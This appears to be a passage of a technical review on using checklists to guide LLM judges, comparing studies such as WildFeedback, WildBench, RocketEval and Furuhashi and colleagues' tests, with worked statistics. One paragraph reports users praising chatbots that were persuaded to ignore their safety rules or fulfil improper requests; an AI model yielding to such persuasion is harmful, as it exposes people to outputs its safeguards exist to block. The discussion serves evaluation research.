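The prompt also instructs the judge to use the checklist, but adds "do not limit your assessment to the checklist". This keeps w below 1 in the formula. The added instruction is useful because the applicant never mentioned spelling but would still want the judge to notice a misspelt name. But it also lets the judge prefer the long letter for its detail and enthusiasm. The prompt has no instruction for cases where the checklist and the judge's own view conflict.

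### What changed with the checklist

Shi and colleagues first had GPT-4o judge 500 random pairs of answers. Without the checklist, it often preferred the answer written without knowledge of the user's preferences. With the checklist, it chose the answer written to fit those preferences more often. It did so over 70% of the time when GPT-4o had written the answers, but only about half the time when smaller models had. The researchers took this to mean that small models are worse at following a user's preferences, and discarded the small models' pairs in which the judge didn't favour the intended answer.

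They then trained small models on the pairs and compared them with models trained on UltraFeedback, a collection in which GPT-4 picks the better answer without any user's complaint to go on. The comparison used 540 requests from users whose conversations weren't in the training data. When the judge had no checklist, the Llama 3 model trained on GPT-4o's WildFeedback answers won 45.5% of comparisons against its UltraFeedback counterpart and lost 38.8%. When the judge had the checklist, the WildFeedback model won 50.8%.

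The gain is about 29 wins in 540 comparisons. The requests were the same both times, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance unless the checklist changed more than about 210 results to or from a win. Without a checklist, the judge rated 15.7% of the comparisons as ties, so some of the new wins could be former ties rather than former losses.

The researchers also compared GPT-4o with people at two of the steps:

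| Task | GPT-4o and people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting satisfaction (kappa) | 0.685 | 0.700 |
| Detecting dissatisfaction (kappa) | 0.504 | 0.541 |
| Comparing answers with a checklist (exact agreement) | 57.14% | 63.27% |
| Comparing answers with a checklist (kappa) | 0.372 | 0.436 |

Six experts compared answers in 200 conversations, with at least two experts on each. GPT-4o came close to the level of agreement among people, but that level is low. Both kappas imply chance agreement of about a third, as one would expect if the researchers had merged the five verdicts into three. These figures are therefore closer to the 66% that GPT-4 reached on MT-Bench with ties included than to the better-known 85% without them. With 200 conversations, the margin of error is about ±7 percentage points, so the gap between GPT-4o and the people could be noise.

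### The same preferences on both sides

The result for the 500 pairs partly follows from the method. GPT-4o wrote the preferred answers from a list of preferences, and the judge then used the same list as its checklist, so it should pick those answers.

That would happen even if the list were wrong. Suppose GPT-4o had misread the applicant's complaint as a wish for a warmer tone. The checklist would have included warmth, GPT-4o would have written a warmer letter, and the judge would have chosen it. The comparison would have counted as a success, but the applicant would still have had no letter that fitted the form. The experiment shows that GPT-4o can follow a list of preferences both as a writer and as a judge, but it doesn't test whether the list matches the user's wishes.

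The human check has the same gap. The experts compared the answers using the same checklist, without needing to ask the person who had made the request, so they too would have had reason to choose the warm letter. Their agreement with GPT-4o shows that people and the model apply a checklist in roughly the same way. Shi and colleagues didn't measure agreement without a checklist, so we can't tell from the 57.14% whether the checklist brought the judge's choices closer to people's.

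The comparison of trained models is less circular, because neither model was given the test users' preferences when it answered. Still, GPT-4o had summarised the complaints behind both the training answers and the test checklists. If its summaries tend to include the same requests, such as one for more specific detail, a model could learn to meet them whether or not they reflected what users wanted. GPT-4o also wrote the training answers and judged the results, so the experiment can't separate users' preferences from GPT-4o's biases.

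The researchers cited judges' preference for long answers and for their own answers as reasons to use a checklist, but they didn't measure either bias with and without one. They also didn't swap the order of the answers, so the study didn't test the predictions about length and position bias. The complaint labels alone wouldn't have been enough to test for length bias. When people labelled a sample by hand, half of the complaints (50.4%) were requests for a revision, which could be about anything. Only 5.5% asked for more detail, and the 7.0% about style covered both answers that were too long and answers that were too short.

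The nearest test of the first prediction is *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024), which studied requests that leave out something important, such as "Is coffee good for you?" from a person who may have high blood pressure. For each of 1,881 such requests, models wrote about nine follow-up questions, and GPT-4o picked a consistent set of answers to represent one possible user. These questions and answers serve the same purpose in the prompt as a user-derived checklist, although the users are invented.

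In one version of the experiment, only the judges saw the extra information, and the answers they compared were written without it, as before. Agreement among the judges rose by 8 to 11 percentage points. Across the experiment, they also cited style, tone or length less often in their reasons, by 5 to 7 points. This fits the prediction, but the judges gave their reasons after the verdict, and GPT-4's explanations in the answer-order tests show that such reasons can sound sensible without being what led to the verdict.

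Judges can agree more with each other without agreeing more with people. The table shows the win rates of the first and second model in each pair, before and after the evaluators received the information. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Pair | LLM judges | People |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39–53 → 54–46 | 40–49 → 41–51 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 47–47 → 45–55 | 59–38 → 46–36 |
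| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 55–39 → 47–53 | 39–54 → 37–50 |

The information changed the judges' preferred model in the first and third pairs and broke a near-tie in the second. People kept the same favourite in all three. With the information, the judges and the people agreed on the winner only for Gemma and Jamba. People rated 100 requests per pair, too few to establish which model won the closer comparisons, so these results suggest but don't prove that the judges got worse.

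The judges' ties fell from between 6% and 8% to less than 1%. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that the judges check the stated conditions one by one and so turn small differences into a preference. A user-derived checklist could have the same effect, and a model might win because it met one more item that the user hardly cared about.

*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested LLM judges of harmful content and found that giving them an explanation of the request consistently improved their accuracy on one dataset but made no significant difference on another.

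### Whose wishes reach the checklist

A checklist drawn from chat logs can only represent users who complained and whose complaints the software detected. Shi and colleagues tested GPT-4o's detection on 50 conversations containing more than 500 messages. When GPT-4o labelled a message as dissatisfied, it was right 83.3% of the time (precision), but it found only 48.4% of the dissatisfied messages (recall), so more than half of the complaints never became checklists. If GPT-4o misses users who quietly rephrase their question more often than users who say the answer is wrong, the checklists will underrepresent polite users.

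The precision may not hold for all 148,715 conversations either. Together with the reported accuracy of 81.8%, the figures imply that about 30% of the messages in the sample were complaints. In 500 messages, that would be about 148 complaints. GPT-4o would have found 72 of them and wrongly flagged 14 of the other 352 messages, a false-alarm rate of 4%. But across the full set, it labelled only 4.4% of messages as dissatisfied. At the same false-alarm rate, most of those labels would be wrong.

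The true rate is probably lower, because long conversations with many complaints offer more chances to mislabel an ordinary follow-up. The sample's conversations averaged more than ten messages, compared with about four in the full set of multi-turn conversations. But the calculation still shows why a precision of 83.3% on a sample full of complaints can't be applied to the whole collection.

People can also disagree about what counts as a complaint. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 34 WildChat conversations, and counted 30 of the 34 second messages as feedback. Their broad definition included rephrasing a question or asking for missing information. With a similar definition, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback in their fully labelled conversations.

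Dissatisfied users are over-represented in WildChat, where GPT-4o labelled 27,711 messages as dissatisfied and 8,186 as satisfied. The balance depends on how users can give feedback. In one week of Bing Copilot use, Lin and colleagues found that thumbs ratings were more often positive and written comments more often negative. Checklists have to be drawn from the written comments, because a thumbs-down doesn't show what was wrong.

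A checklist drawn from a complaint mostly covers the faults of one particular answer, because people rarely list what it got right. The applicant objected to the length and the praise but didn't mention the start date, because the first letter had included it. A new letter could therefore leave out the start date and still pass both items on the checklist. The judge would detect the omission only if it went beyond the checklist and again relied on its own standard.

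Shi and colleagues acknowledge the bias towards dissatisfied users and recommend adding collected or simulated feedback from satisfied and neutral ones. Collecting feedback would help with the missing start date, since a satisfied user might say which parts to keep. Simulating it would help less because a model would again have to guess what people like.

The researchers wanted to learn what most people prefer, not what one person with unusual tastes wants. They sorted the requests and preferences into 70 groups by similarity, took the ten from each group whose preferences were most like the others, and removed duplicates and nonsensical tasks, which left 540 test items. Each checklist came from a single user with typical preferences.

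That choice is reasonable for ranking general chatbots, but it makes the test less informative about the original argument. The judge might have guessed a typical wish, such as a shorter answer, without a checklist, so a checklist has less to add than it would for an unusual wish. The gain of 5.3 points could therefore understate the value of knowing a particular user's wishes. The selection also can't correct for who complained. The most typical preference among dissatisfied users of a free chatbot may not be typical of users in general.

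Some of what users want should not count when judging an answer. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average. In examples they read, users praised the chatbot for not refusing an improper request, or encouraged it after persuading it to ignore its safety rules. A system that treats every satisfied user as evidence of a good answer would learn from these cases too. Complaints can mislead in a similar way, since a user may object that an answer is too cautious. A user may also call a correct fact an error, and a checklist based on that complaint would reward the mistake.

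Shi and colleagues responded by adding "The response should be safe" to the instructions for writing preferred answers and by filtering out some conversations with OpenAI's moderation software. They say that this isn't foolproof and that future work needs better filters. The judge's prompt has no such line about safety, so if a harmful wish gets through the filters and onto a checklist, the judge may mark down an answer for being safe.

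## Grading the same answers with and without a checklist

The WildFeedback researchers compared their judge with people only when it had a checklist. Other researchers have tested judges both with and without one, but nearly all their checklists came from a model that read the request or from the researchers themselves, rather than from user feedback. Their experiments test whether a list of criteria helps a judge, not whether users supply better criteria.

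### Where the items come from

Zhou and Tan (2026), in *AutoChecklist*, built a software library that reproduces published checklist methods, and sorted the methods into five groups:

| Method | Source of the items | One checklist for |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The request, sometimes with a reference answer | Each request |
| Contrastive | Differences between better and worse answers | Each request |
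| Deductive | Qualities that experts defined, such as coherence | A whole dataset |
| Interactive | What people and models say when they think aloud while grading | A whole dataset |
| Inductive | Feedback, reviews or other observations | A whole dataset |

Only the inductive method starts from feedback. A direct checklist for the cover letter would miss the 200-word limit.

Zhou and Tan tested the inductive method only on academic peer review. They had a model turn 1,000 sentences of criticism from a machine-learning conference's paper reviews into a checklist for grading authors' replies. On 100 replies, the scores gave some indication of whether a reviewer would later change the paper's rating (0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A deductive checklist reached 0.67, too small a difference to matter with so few replies. They did not compare either checklist with a judge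 that had none.

### One verdict or many small ones

In a **guided verdict**, the judge reads the checklist and then gives a single overall judgement, either a score for one answer or a choice between two. It decides how much each item on the checklist counts and may also consider things not on it.

In **itemised scoring**, the judge looks at one answer and replies yes or no to each item, and a program adds up the replies:

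score = number of items passed / number of items

If some items matter more than others, each can have a weight:

score = Σ (wᵢ × passᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

where passᵢ is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. Suppose the applicant's checklist asks for a letter under 200 words, no flattery, two relevant facts and a start date. The 170-word letter passes all four items and scores 1. The 420-word letter passes two and scores 0.5. If the word limit has a weight of 5 and the other items 1 each, the longer letter's score drops to 2/8, or 0.25.

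The judge grades one letter at a time, so it can't favour a letter for being first or second. This advantage comes from grading the letters separately, not from the checklist. An ordinary score from 1 to 10 has the same advantage, but using a checklist to choose between two letters does not.

Other errors remain. Suppose one letter truly meets all five items on a checklist, another meets four, and the judge marks each item correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. The better letter will score higher about 66% of the time, tie 26% of the time and lose 8% of the time. Ties are common because five items allow only six different scores.

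The order of the items can also matter. Wei, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *RocketEval*, gave judges a series of checklist questions as one conversation and filled in all the earlier replies, as "yes" in one run and "no" in the next. The more replies the judge had seen, the more often its next one depended on them, especially in small models. *RocketEval* therefore asks each question in a separate prompt. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *CheckEval*, noticed no difference between asking questions one at a time and in groups, so the problem may be confined to some judges or prompts.

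When every checklist item counts equally, a high score can hide a serious fault. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a speaker mentions a rock concert so loud that New Zealand's earthquake monitors detected it, and the chatbot replies that it had heard that before and thought it "was really cool". The judge failed the reply on whether every sentence related to the topic but passed it on the other seven items, such as grammar and clarity, for a score of 0.88. That score is fair for natural-sounding language, which the checklist measured, but it would be far too generous as an overall grade if the reply really were off topic.

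Scoring with a checklist doesn't rule out verbosity bias or self-preference either. A longer answer has more chances to satisfy the checklist's items, and a judge may still favour its own style when scoring whether the tone is engaging.

### WildBench and the limits of rankings

*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) used checklists to guide judges' verdicts on answers to 1,024 difficult requests from WildChat. The requests came from real users, but GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus wrote the checklists, which had five to ten questions each and were reviewed by people. One user wanted a "beautiful and poetic" essay of more than 1,200 words about the G20 summit, with references to ancient Indian history. The published checklist covers each of these requirements, and also whether the structure is clear and logical. Most of its questions restate parts of the request, so a careful judge could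 have worked them out without help.

GPT-4 Turbo was the judge. In one version of the test it compared each model's answers with those of three baseline models, and in the other it scored single answers from 1 to 10. In both cases, Lin and colleagues told it to write an analysis before its verdict.

The benchmark's best-known results are its correlations with Chatbot Arena ratings, 0.98 for the pairwise results and 0.95 for the direct scores. Both were calculated on only the six strongest of 14 models. With six models, the usual 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.95 runs from about 0.60 to 0.99. Arena-Hard, a rival benchmark, had a correlation of 0.91, which is inside that interval, so the difference is not enough to show which benchmark is better.

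They also don't show what the checklist contributed. To test that, Lin and colleagues removed it from the direct-scoring prompt, and the correlation across all models fell from 0.925 to 0.905. But their main results give 0.940 for direct scores with checklists across all 14 models, and they don't explain why this differs from 0.925. That difference of 0.015 is almost as large as the checklist's apparent effect of 0.020. They report no such test for pairwise comparison.

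Even a well-measured correlation between rankings is weaker evidence than agreement on single answers. Each model's score is an average over many requests, so many of a judge's mistakes can cancel out. Models are also easy to rank correctly when some are much better than others.

In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) measured the second problem using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Across 21 models, WildBench's pairwise ranking had a tau of 0.824 with Chatbot Arena, but only 0.440 for pairs less than 10 points apart on WildBench. Ignoring ties, the two rankings agreed on the order of about 91% of all pairs but only 72% of the close ones. For length-controlled AlpacaEval, tau fell from 0.869 to 0.196 for models less than 2 points apart, which means agreement fell from about 93%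 of pairs to 60%, when chance would give 50%. Xu and colleagues point out that developers usually want to compare similar models, such as two versions of their own.

### Small judges with someone else's checklist

Wei and colleagues' results show the difference between ranking models and judging single answers particularly clearly. They wanted a cheap replacement for GPT-4o as a judge. GPT-4o writes five to ten questions for each request once, and a small model then applies them to any number of answers. The small model doesn't simply answer yes or no. Its score for an item is

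P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

so an item about which it is unsure counts as roughly half a pass. The answer's score is the average over all items.

To measure agreement on single comparisons, the researchers scored the MT-Bench answers and checked which of two answers scored higher, counting differences under 0.1 as ties. This table shows agreement with the human votes, ties included:

| Judge | No checklist | Same six questions for every request | Questions written for the request |
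|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo | 57.8% | 53.1% | 63.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.6% | 46.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 37.9% | 43.9% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.1% | 46.5% | 60.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.6% | 36.5% | 33.6% |

Two people agreed with each other 64.7% of the time, and GPT-4o without a checklist agreed with people 66.6% of the time. Random guessing would give 33%. The questions specific to each request made most of the small judges much better. The six general questions, on qualities such as helpfulness and depth, helped some of the weakest judges but made the two strongest in the table worse, so splitting a judgement into yes/no items is not enough by itself.

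Part of the improvement probably comes from GPT-4o's knowledge. For a request to find the date 15 days after Christmas 2024, one checklist item is whether the response includes "Jan 9 2025". Such an item contains the answer, so it helps the judge as a reference answer would, but it would mislead the judge if GPT-4o had made a mistake. Wei and colleagues didn't report itemised results for GPT-4o or the 70-billion-parameter models in these comparisons. The gains they found may not carry over to a judge that could have written the questions itself.

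They also adjusted how much each item counts, using scores that people or strong models had already given to some answers. A statistical model learned to predict those scores from the item results, and its prediction counted for more when the scores were well spread out. In an engineering problem with seven items, equal weights would be 0.143 each. After the adjustment, calculating the radial stress had a weight of 0.296, and finding the cylinder's inner radius, an easy step, had a weight of 0.069.

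This reweighting improved the rankings of several judges. On WildBench, the rank correlation between Llama 3.2 1B's scores for 12 models and their Chatbot Arena ratings rose from −0.357 to 0.846. But the same judge's agreement with people on pairs of MT-Bench answers rose only from 33.6% to 41.9%. Reweighting raised agreement on pairs for five of the 13 small judges and lowered it for the other eight, and the average rose only from 56.6% to 56.8%.

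Gemma 2 2B had a rank correlation of 0.965, close to GPT-4o's 0.979, so a developer could use it to rank very different models. Grading 1,000 sets of answers to WildBench with it would cost about $28, compared with $3,400 for GPT-4o. But it agreed with people on only about 57% of pairs, which is too low to rely on it for choosing which of two letters to send.

### Agreement between judges

Lee and colleagues tested checklist scoring on summaries and chatbot conversations. People chose the qualities to assess and wrote the first questions, then GPT-4o added variations and removed duplicates. For the summaries, this produced about 25 questions per quality. Twelve judges, including GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, answered the questions. The researchers compared the results with those from G-Eval, Liu and colleagues' method, which asks for one score from 1 to 5.

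On summaries, the checklist brought all 12 judges closer to the human ratings, and the average correlation rose from 0.40 to 0.48. GPT-4o improved from 0.32 to 0.50, but GPT-4 Turbo only from 0.51 to 0.52. On conversations, 10 of the 12 judges improved, while Mistral Small fell from 0.58 to 0.47. These correlations are for single summaries and replies, so they are better evidence than WildBench's, which are for rankings of models. The questions that GPT-4o added made little difference. Without them, the average correlation on summaries was 0.46.

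The judges also agreed with each other more often. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, rose from 0.19 to 0.48 on summaries and from 0.34 to 0.45 on conversations. Some of this gain may come from the change of scale, since Fleiss' kappa treats a 3 and a 4 as complete disagreement. However, Lee and colleagues report that the yes/no format didn't explain the whole gain in a further test. For the three GPT-4 models on conversations, kappa rose only from 0.50 to 0.54. Higher agreement helps a researcher who has to replace one judge with another, but judges that agree can all be making the same mistake.

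Lee and colleagues mention a weakness of yes/no items for longer texts. If the first half of a story is clear and the second half is muddled, neither "yes" nor "no" is a good answer to whether the story is clear.

*TICK*, which Cook and colleagues published in 2024, is simpler. A model writes a short list of yes/no questions from the request alone, and an answer's score is the share of them it passes. Zhou and Tan tested their own version on 100 RewardBench pairs, with GPT-5 mini writing the questions and GPT-5 answering them. The preferred answer scored higher in 75 pairs, lower in 10 and the same in 15. With a contrastive method, the counts were 70, 16 and 14. The scores clearly help identify the better answer, but Zhou and Tan didn't test whether GPT-5 would have done as well or better without a checklist.

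### Eight judges and six kinds of checklist

The most direct test of whether checklists help comes from Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*. They had eight judges, from 7-billion-parameter models to GPT-4o, grade the same answers with and without checklists, and used two sets of human labels:

- LLMBar has 885 pairs of answers, some of which its creators designed to mislead LLM judges. Its annotators agreed with each other more than 90% of the time.
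- InFoBench has 250 single answers, five for each of 50 tasks, with scores from 1 to 5 by three experts. Their scores correlated at only 0.353 on the easier tasks and 0.519 on the harder ones.

GPT-4o wrote all the checklists from the requests, without feedback from users, using six different prompts. The first was a basic prompt, and the second added an instruction to consider what a good answer might contain. The third and fourth called for half and one and a half times as many items as the basic version, respectively. With the fifth, GPT-4o criticised and revised its own list. The sixth was TICK's prompt without its worked examples.

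With a checklist, the judges marked each item "yes", "no" or "not applicable", then made an overall decision. Without one, they explained their reasoning before deciding. Each judge assessed every pair of answers ten times, five in each order, and the majority verdict counted. Single answers also got ten scores, which the researchers averaged and rounded.

Furuhashi and colleagues suspected that a checklist is necessary only when the judge is uncertain, so they tried using one only for pairs of answers on which the judge's repeated verdicts disagreed. They used the checklist if the number of verdicts in the minority reached a set threshold. For example, if the judge chose answer A seven times and answer B three times, that number was three. A judge that always picked the first answer would split five to five, so this rule also catches verdicts that depend on the order of the answers.

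With six kinds of checklist and eight judges, there were 48 combinations. Selective use brought a statistically significant gain in 20 of them:

| Judge | Significant gains, out of 6 | Worst option on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 | Self-revised checklist |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | No checklist |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5 | Half-length checklist |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 3 | No checklist |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0 | No checklist |
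| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | No checklist |
| Ministral 8B | 0 | No checklist |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | No checklist |

Chance alone would produce two or three significant results in 48 tests at the usual 5% level, far fewer than the 20 found. But the gains all come from four judges, and the six tests for each judge used the same pairs, so they are far from independent. Furuhashi and colleagues don't specify whether the test compared selective checklist use against no checklist or against a checklist on every pair. GPT-4o did worse with a self-revised checklist than with none, so leaving the checklist out of the easy cases could by itself improve its results.

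Having no checklist was the worst option for six of the eight judges, but this count doesn't measure how much worse it was. If the six checklists had nearly identical effects on a judge, having none would come out either best or worst, however small the difference. If that were a coin toss for each judge, having none would be worst for at least six of the eight about 14% of the time. The researchers describe the improvement for small judges on pairs as slight, and suggest that judges may already consider most of what the checklists contain.

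In direct scoring, using checklists selectively brought no significant gain in any of the 48 combinations. The basic checklist was the worst option for four of the eight judges, including GPT-4o, and was worse for them than no checklist. No kind of checklist was best for every judge in either task.

Differences between the two tasks could explain this. LLMBar has more than three times as many items as InFoBench, so smaller gains can reach significance. It also mostly tests whether an answer followed its instructions, which a checklist written from the request covers. Its human labels are much more consistent than InFoBench's.

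### When a sensible item lowers agreement

Furuhashi and colleagues then looked for the items responsible, using Qwen2.5 7B as the judge. They measured how far its average score was from the average human score, with and without the checklist:

effect of the checklist = |human − judge without it| − |human − judge with it|

A positive result means that the checklist moved the judge closer to people. For checklists with a large effect in either direction, they removed one item at a time and measured again:

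effect of removing an item = |human − judge with all items| − |human − judge without that item|

Suppose people give an email 5 out of 5. The judge gives it 5 without a checklist, 3 with one, and 4 when an item about the subject line is removed from the checklist. The checklist's effect is 0 − 2 = −2. Removing the item has an effect of 2 − 1 = +1, so the researchers would call the item "negative".

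By this definition, 42.0% of the items in harmful checklists were negative on LLMBar and 40.7% on InFoBench, though most of the effects were small. These shares aren't surprising, since any improvement counted, however small, and random variation in the judge's scores would make many harmless items look negative.

The researchers compared the generated InFoBench items with checklists that people had written for the same tasks. The human-written lists contained a match for 29 of the 56 generated items (52%) that had brought the judge closer to the human scores, and for 75 of 102 (74%) that had clearly moved it away. Items that people had thought worth checking were therefore more common among the harmful items, meaning those that lowered agreement with human scores. The researchers also read the harmful items from both datasets and considered more than 85% of them reasonable.

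They take this as a sign that the human scores are inconsistent, and call for clearer criteria for human raters as well as for models. The low correlation between the three experts supports this view, but averaging their scores removes some of the noise. If 0.353 and 0.519 are typical correlations between two raters, and their errors are independent, a judge that scored every answer at its true quality would still correlate with the average at about 0.79 on the easier tasks and 0.87 on the harder ones. Noise limits how closely a judge can agree with the human scores, but it doesn't explain why adding a sensible checklist item would lower that agreement.

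One explanation is that people don't add up criteria when they give an overall score. An expert might give 5 to an excellent recommendation letter of 320 words even though the task asked for 250, while a judge whose checklist has a word-count item takes a point off. Both scores are defensible, but the item will look harmful because it lowers the judge's agreement with the expert.

The judge could also have answered a good item incorrectly. Qwen2.5 7B is a small model, and Furuhashi and colleagues didn't report whether its yes/no answers were correct. If it wrongly answered that a 250-word letter was too long, the error would be in that answer, not in the item or the human scores. To tell these cases apart, people would have to answer the individual items as well as give an overall score.

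Lee and colleagues did something close to this. Three people applied the checklists to 20 summaries that already had overall human ratings. Their checklist scores had a correlation of 0.69 with those ratings and 0.72 to 0.73 with the checklist scores of three large language models. Twenty summaries are too few to tell whether these correlations really differ. But people who use a checklist don't exactly reproduce other people's overall ratings, so a judge that applies one perfectly shouldn't be expected to either.

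A checklist item derived from a user could fail the same test even though the user needs it. If hired raters prefer the 420-word cover letter, an item that limits the letter to 200 words will move the judge's scores away from theirs. Furuhashi and colleagues' definition would make it a negative item, even though the applicant can't submit a letter that exceeds the limit.

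## Changing the checklist while the judge stays the same

A researcher can separate the effect of a checklist from the effect of the judge by having one model grade the same answers with two different checklists. Asgari and colleagues did this with their invented cloud systems, where they knew the right verdict on every report.

### Requirements that nobody set

Each of the 12 systems had two planted problems. In one system, anyone on the internet could open a folder of payroll files, and the system kept no log of who did. Each system had two correct reports and four that each contained a single mistake: a missed problem, an invented one, a problem placed on the wrong account, or an exaggerated consequence. Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged each report using a full description of the system and a checklist. A report passed only if Sonnet answered yes to every item.

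The researchers wrote six items for each system. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote another twelve from the system's description.

| Checklist | Correct reports passed | Flawed reports caught |
|---|---|---|
| Six hand-written items | 95.8% | 100% |
| Twelve model-written items | 4.2% | 100% |

Of 24 correct reports, 23 passed the hand-written checklist and one passed the model-written checklist. Results were similar across Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, with 95.8% to 100% of correct reports passing the hand-written checklist and 0% to 4.2% passing the model-written one. Rewriting the items as a paragraph, or scoring each from 1 to 5, changed Sonnet's results by at most about four percentage points.

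Each of Opus's checklist items looks sensible on its own. For the payroll system, they include whether the report recommends closing public access and whether it mentions missing safeguards against deletion. The correct reports did neither, because the task was to report the main problems, not fixes or every minor gap.

The experiment compares checklist writers who knew the standard with one that had to guess it, so it shouldn't be read as a contest between people and models. The researchers who wrote the short list had also planted the problems and decided what a correct report must contain. Opus was told to write a checklist for deciding whether a report was correct, but it wasn't told what a correct report had to contain or that remedies were optional.

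Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, found a similar gap with other judges. They selected 1,147 difficult pairs of answers. In many pairs, the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Experts wrote a checklist for each request without seeing the answers. Judges were 27 percentage points more accurate with the experts' checklists than with checklists written by models. The models restated explicit instructions well but missed requirements that a request only implied, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people.

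Hand-written checklists aren't always rated best. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), annotators preferred a checklist that software had merged from the contents of several reports over a human-written one and a model-written one. But they ranked the lists partly by how much important content each covered, and a list can cover that content well while also including requirements the task doesn't need.

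### When every item must pass

Suppose a checklist has ten items, and the judge wrongly fails 5% of good answers on each. If these errors are independent, the share of good answers that pass all ten is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

so the checklist rejects 40% of good answers, although no single item looks bad. Errors needn't be independent in practice, but Asgari and colleagues found that multiplying the items' separate pass rates predicted the overall rate to within 2 points for 12 versions of their checklists.

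A longer checklist doesn't always make the judge reject more correct reports. When the researchers increased the hand-written items from two to six, the share of flawed reports caught rose from 52.1% to 100%, while the share of correct reports that passed stayed at 95.8%. With only Opus's four most important items, 20.8% of correct reports passed.

Allowing one failed item makes the rule much more lenient. In the ten-item example, the share of good answers that pass becomes

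0.95¹⁰ + 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.91

Asgari and colleagues tried this on a larger set of 108 reports, 36 of them correct, with a different checklist that Opus had drafted. They kept the judge's answers to the items and changed only the rule. The number of correct reports that passed rose from 2 (5.6%) to 25 (69.4%). Three rounds of rewording by the model had left the number at 2.

The lenient rule also lets real faults through. If a bad answer breaks one of the ten items and the judge notices, the answer still has a 63% chance of passing, because it fails only if the judge also wrongly fails it on one of the other nine. In the payroll system, the hand-written list catches five of the six flawed reports in the larger set, but four of those five fail only one item. With one failure allowed, those four would pass. The rule works for a checklist full of unnecessary items, but not for one whose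 items all matter. For the cover letter, it would pass a 420-word letter that met every requirement except the 200-word limit.

Item weights matter less when the judge only has to choose between two answers. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined the same item scores in four ways, varying the weights and groupings. Accuracy stayed between 72.2% and 73.2% with one judge and between 71.3% and 73.3% with another. One reason may be that an unnecessary item that both answers fail lowers both scores and leaves the better answer ahead, whereas if answers have to reach a pass mark, the same item can cause both to be rejected.

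An overly strict checklist can also look excellent in a test. Opus's draft passed 5.6% of correct reports and caught 98.6% of flawed ones. If nine test reports in ten are flawed, its accuracy is

0.9 × 98.6% + 0.1 × 5.6% ≈ 89%

On a set with equal numbers of correct and flawed reports, it would be 52%, about the same as guessing. Developers often build test sets by planting errors, so most items are flawed. Asgari and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the two rates separately, which is equivalent to reporting false rejects and false accepts.

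### Strict items on human-labelled answers

Asgari and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on two collections with human labels. RAGTruth has answers and news summaries, labelled by whether they contain anything the source doesn't support. SummEdits has summaries labelled by whether they are consistent with their source, and the researchers used only the summaries of conversations and meetings. For each collection, Opus wrote ten general checklist items in order of importance, and Sonnet graded with the first three, the first six or all ten.

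| Items | RAGTruth: good passed | RAGTruth: flawed caught | SummEdits: good passed | SummEdits: flawed caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6% | 88.1% | 91.1% | 76.0% |
| 3 | 77.5% | 92.5% | 86.3% | 77.4% |
| 6 | 55.6% | 96.2% | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| 10 | 41.2% | 95.0% | 76.7% | 83.6% |

On SummEdits, using ten items raised the share of good summaries rejected by 14 points and the share of flawed ones rejected by about 8, which might be worthwhile if false accepts do serious harm. On RAGTruth, the increases were 39 points for good responses and 7 for flawed ones. One RAGTruth item prohibited conclusions or generalisations beyond what the source directly supports, and the judge failed 21 or 22 of the 40 faithful answers to questions on that item alone, depending on the run. Answering a question from several passages takes some inference, which the human annotators had accepted.

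The checklist's presentation affected the results on RAGTruth, unlike in the cloud test. When Sonnet read the ten items as a paragraph and gave one verdict, it passed 75.0% of the good answers. It could then pass an answer despite a borderline inference that would have failed the answer under a rule requiring every item to pass.

Neither collection came with a hand-written checklist. The results confirm that strict items lead the judge to reject good answers, but they don't repeat the comparison between a writer who knows the standard and one who doesn't.

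### Credit and blame for each item

When a checklist rejects too many good answers, someone has to find the items responsible. Counting how often each item fails an answer is misleading, because several items may fail the same one. Asgari and colleagues divide each rejection equally among the items that caused it:

share of each failed item = 1 / number of items the answer failed

An item's credit is the sum of its shares over bad answers, and its blame is the sum over good answers. The items that an answer fails get equal shares because each is equally likely to be the one that first makes the answer fail when items are added to an empty checklist in random order. Game theorists call this way of dividing a joint result among its contributors the Shapley value.

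Suppose the applicant has accepted two cover letters and rejected three. The checklist has four items: length, no flattery, a start date, and an engaging opening. A model added the last item.

| Letter | Applicant's decision | Items failed | Share of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reject | Start date | 1 |
| 2 | Reject | Length, flattery | 1/2 |
| 3 | Reject | Length, flattery, opening | 1/3 |
| 4 | Accept | Opening | 1 (blame) |
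| 5 | Accept | None | – |

The start date has a credit of 1, length and flattery have 0.83 each, and the opening has 0.33. The credits add up to 3, one for each rejected letter. The opening also has all the blame. Removing it lets only letter 4 pass, because letter 3 still fails on length and flattery. Removing the start date would let letter 1 pass.

The researcher could also remove either the length item or the flattery item without changing a verdict, but removing both would let letter 2 pass. The researcher therefore has to repeat the calculation after every deletion. The credit each item gets also depends on the examples. If none of the rejected letters had been too long, the word limit would have received no credit, even though the applicant can't submit a letter that breaks it.

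### When a model revises the list

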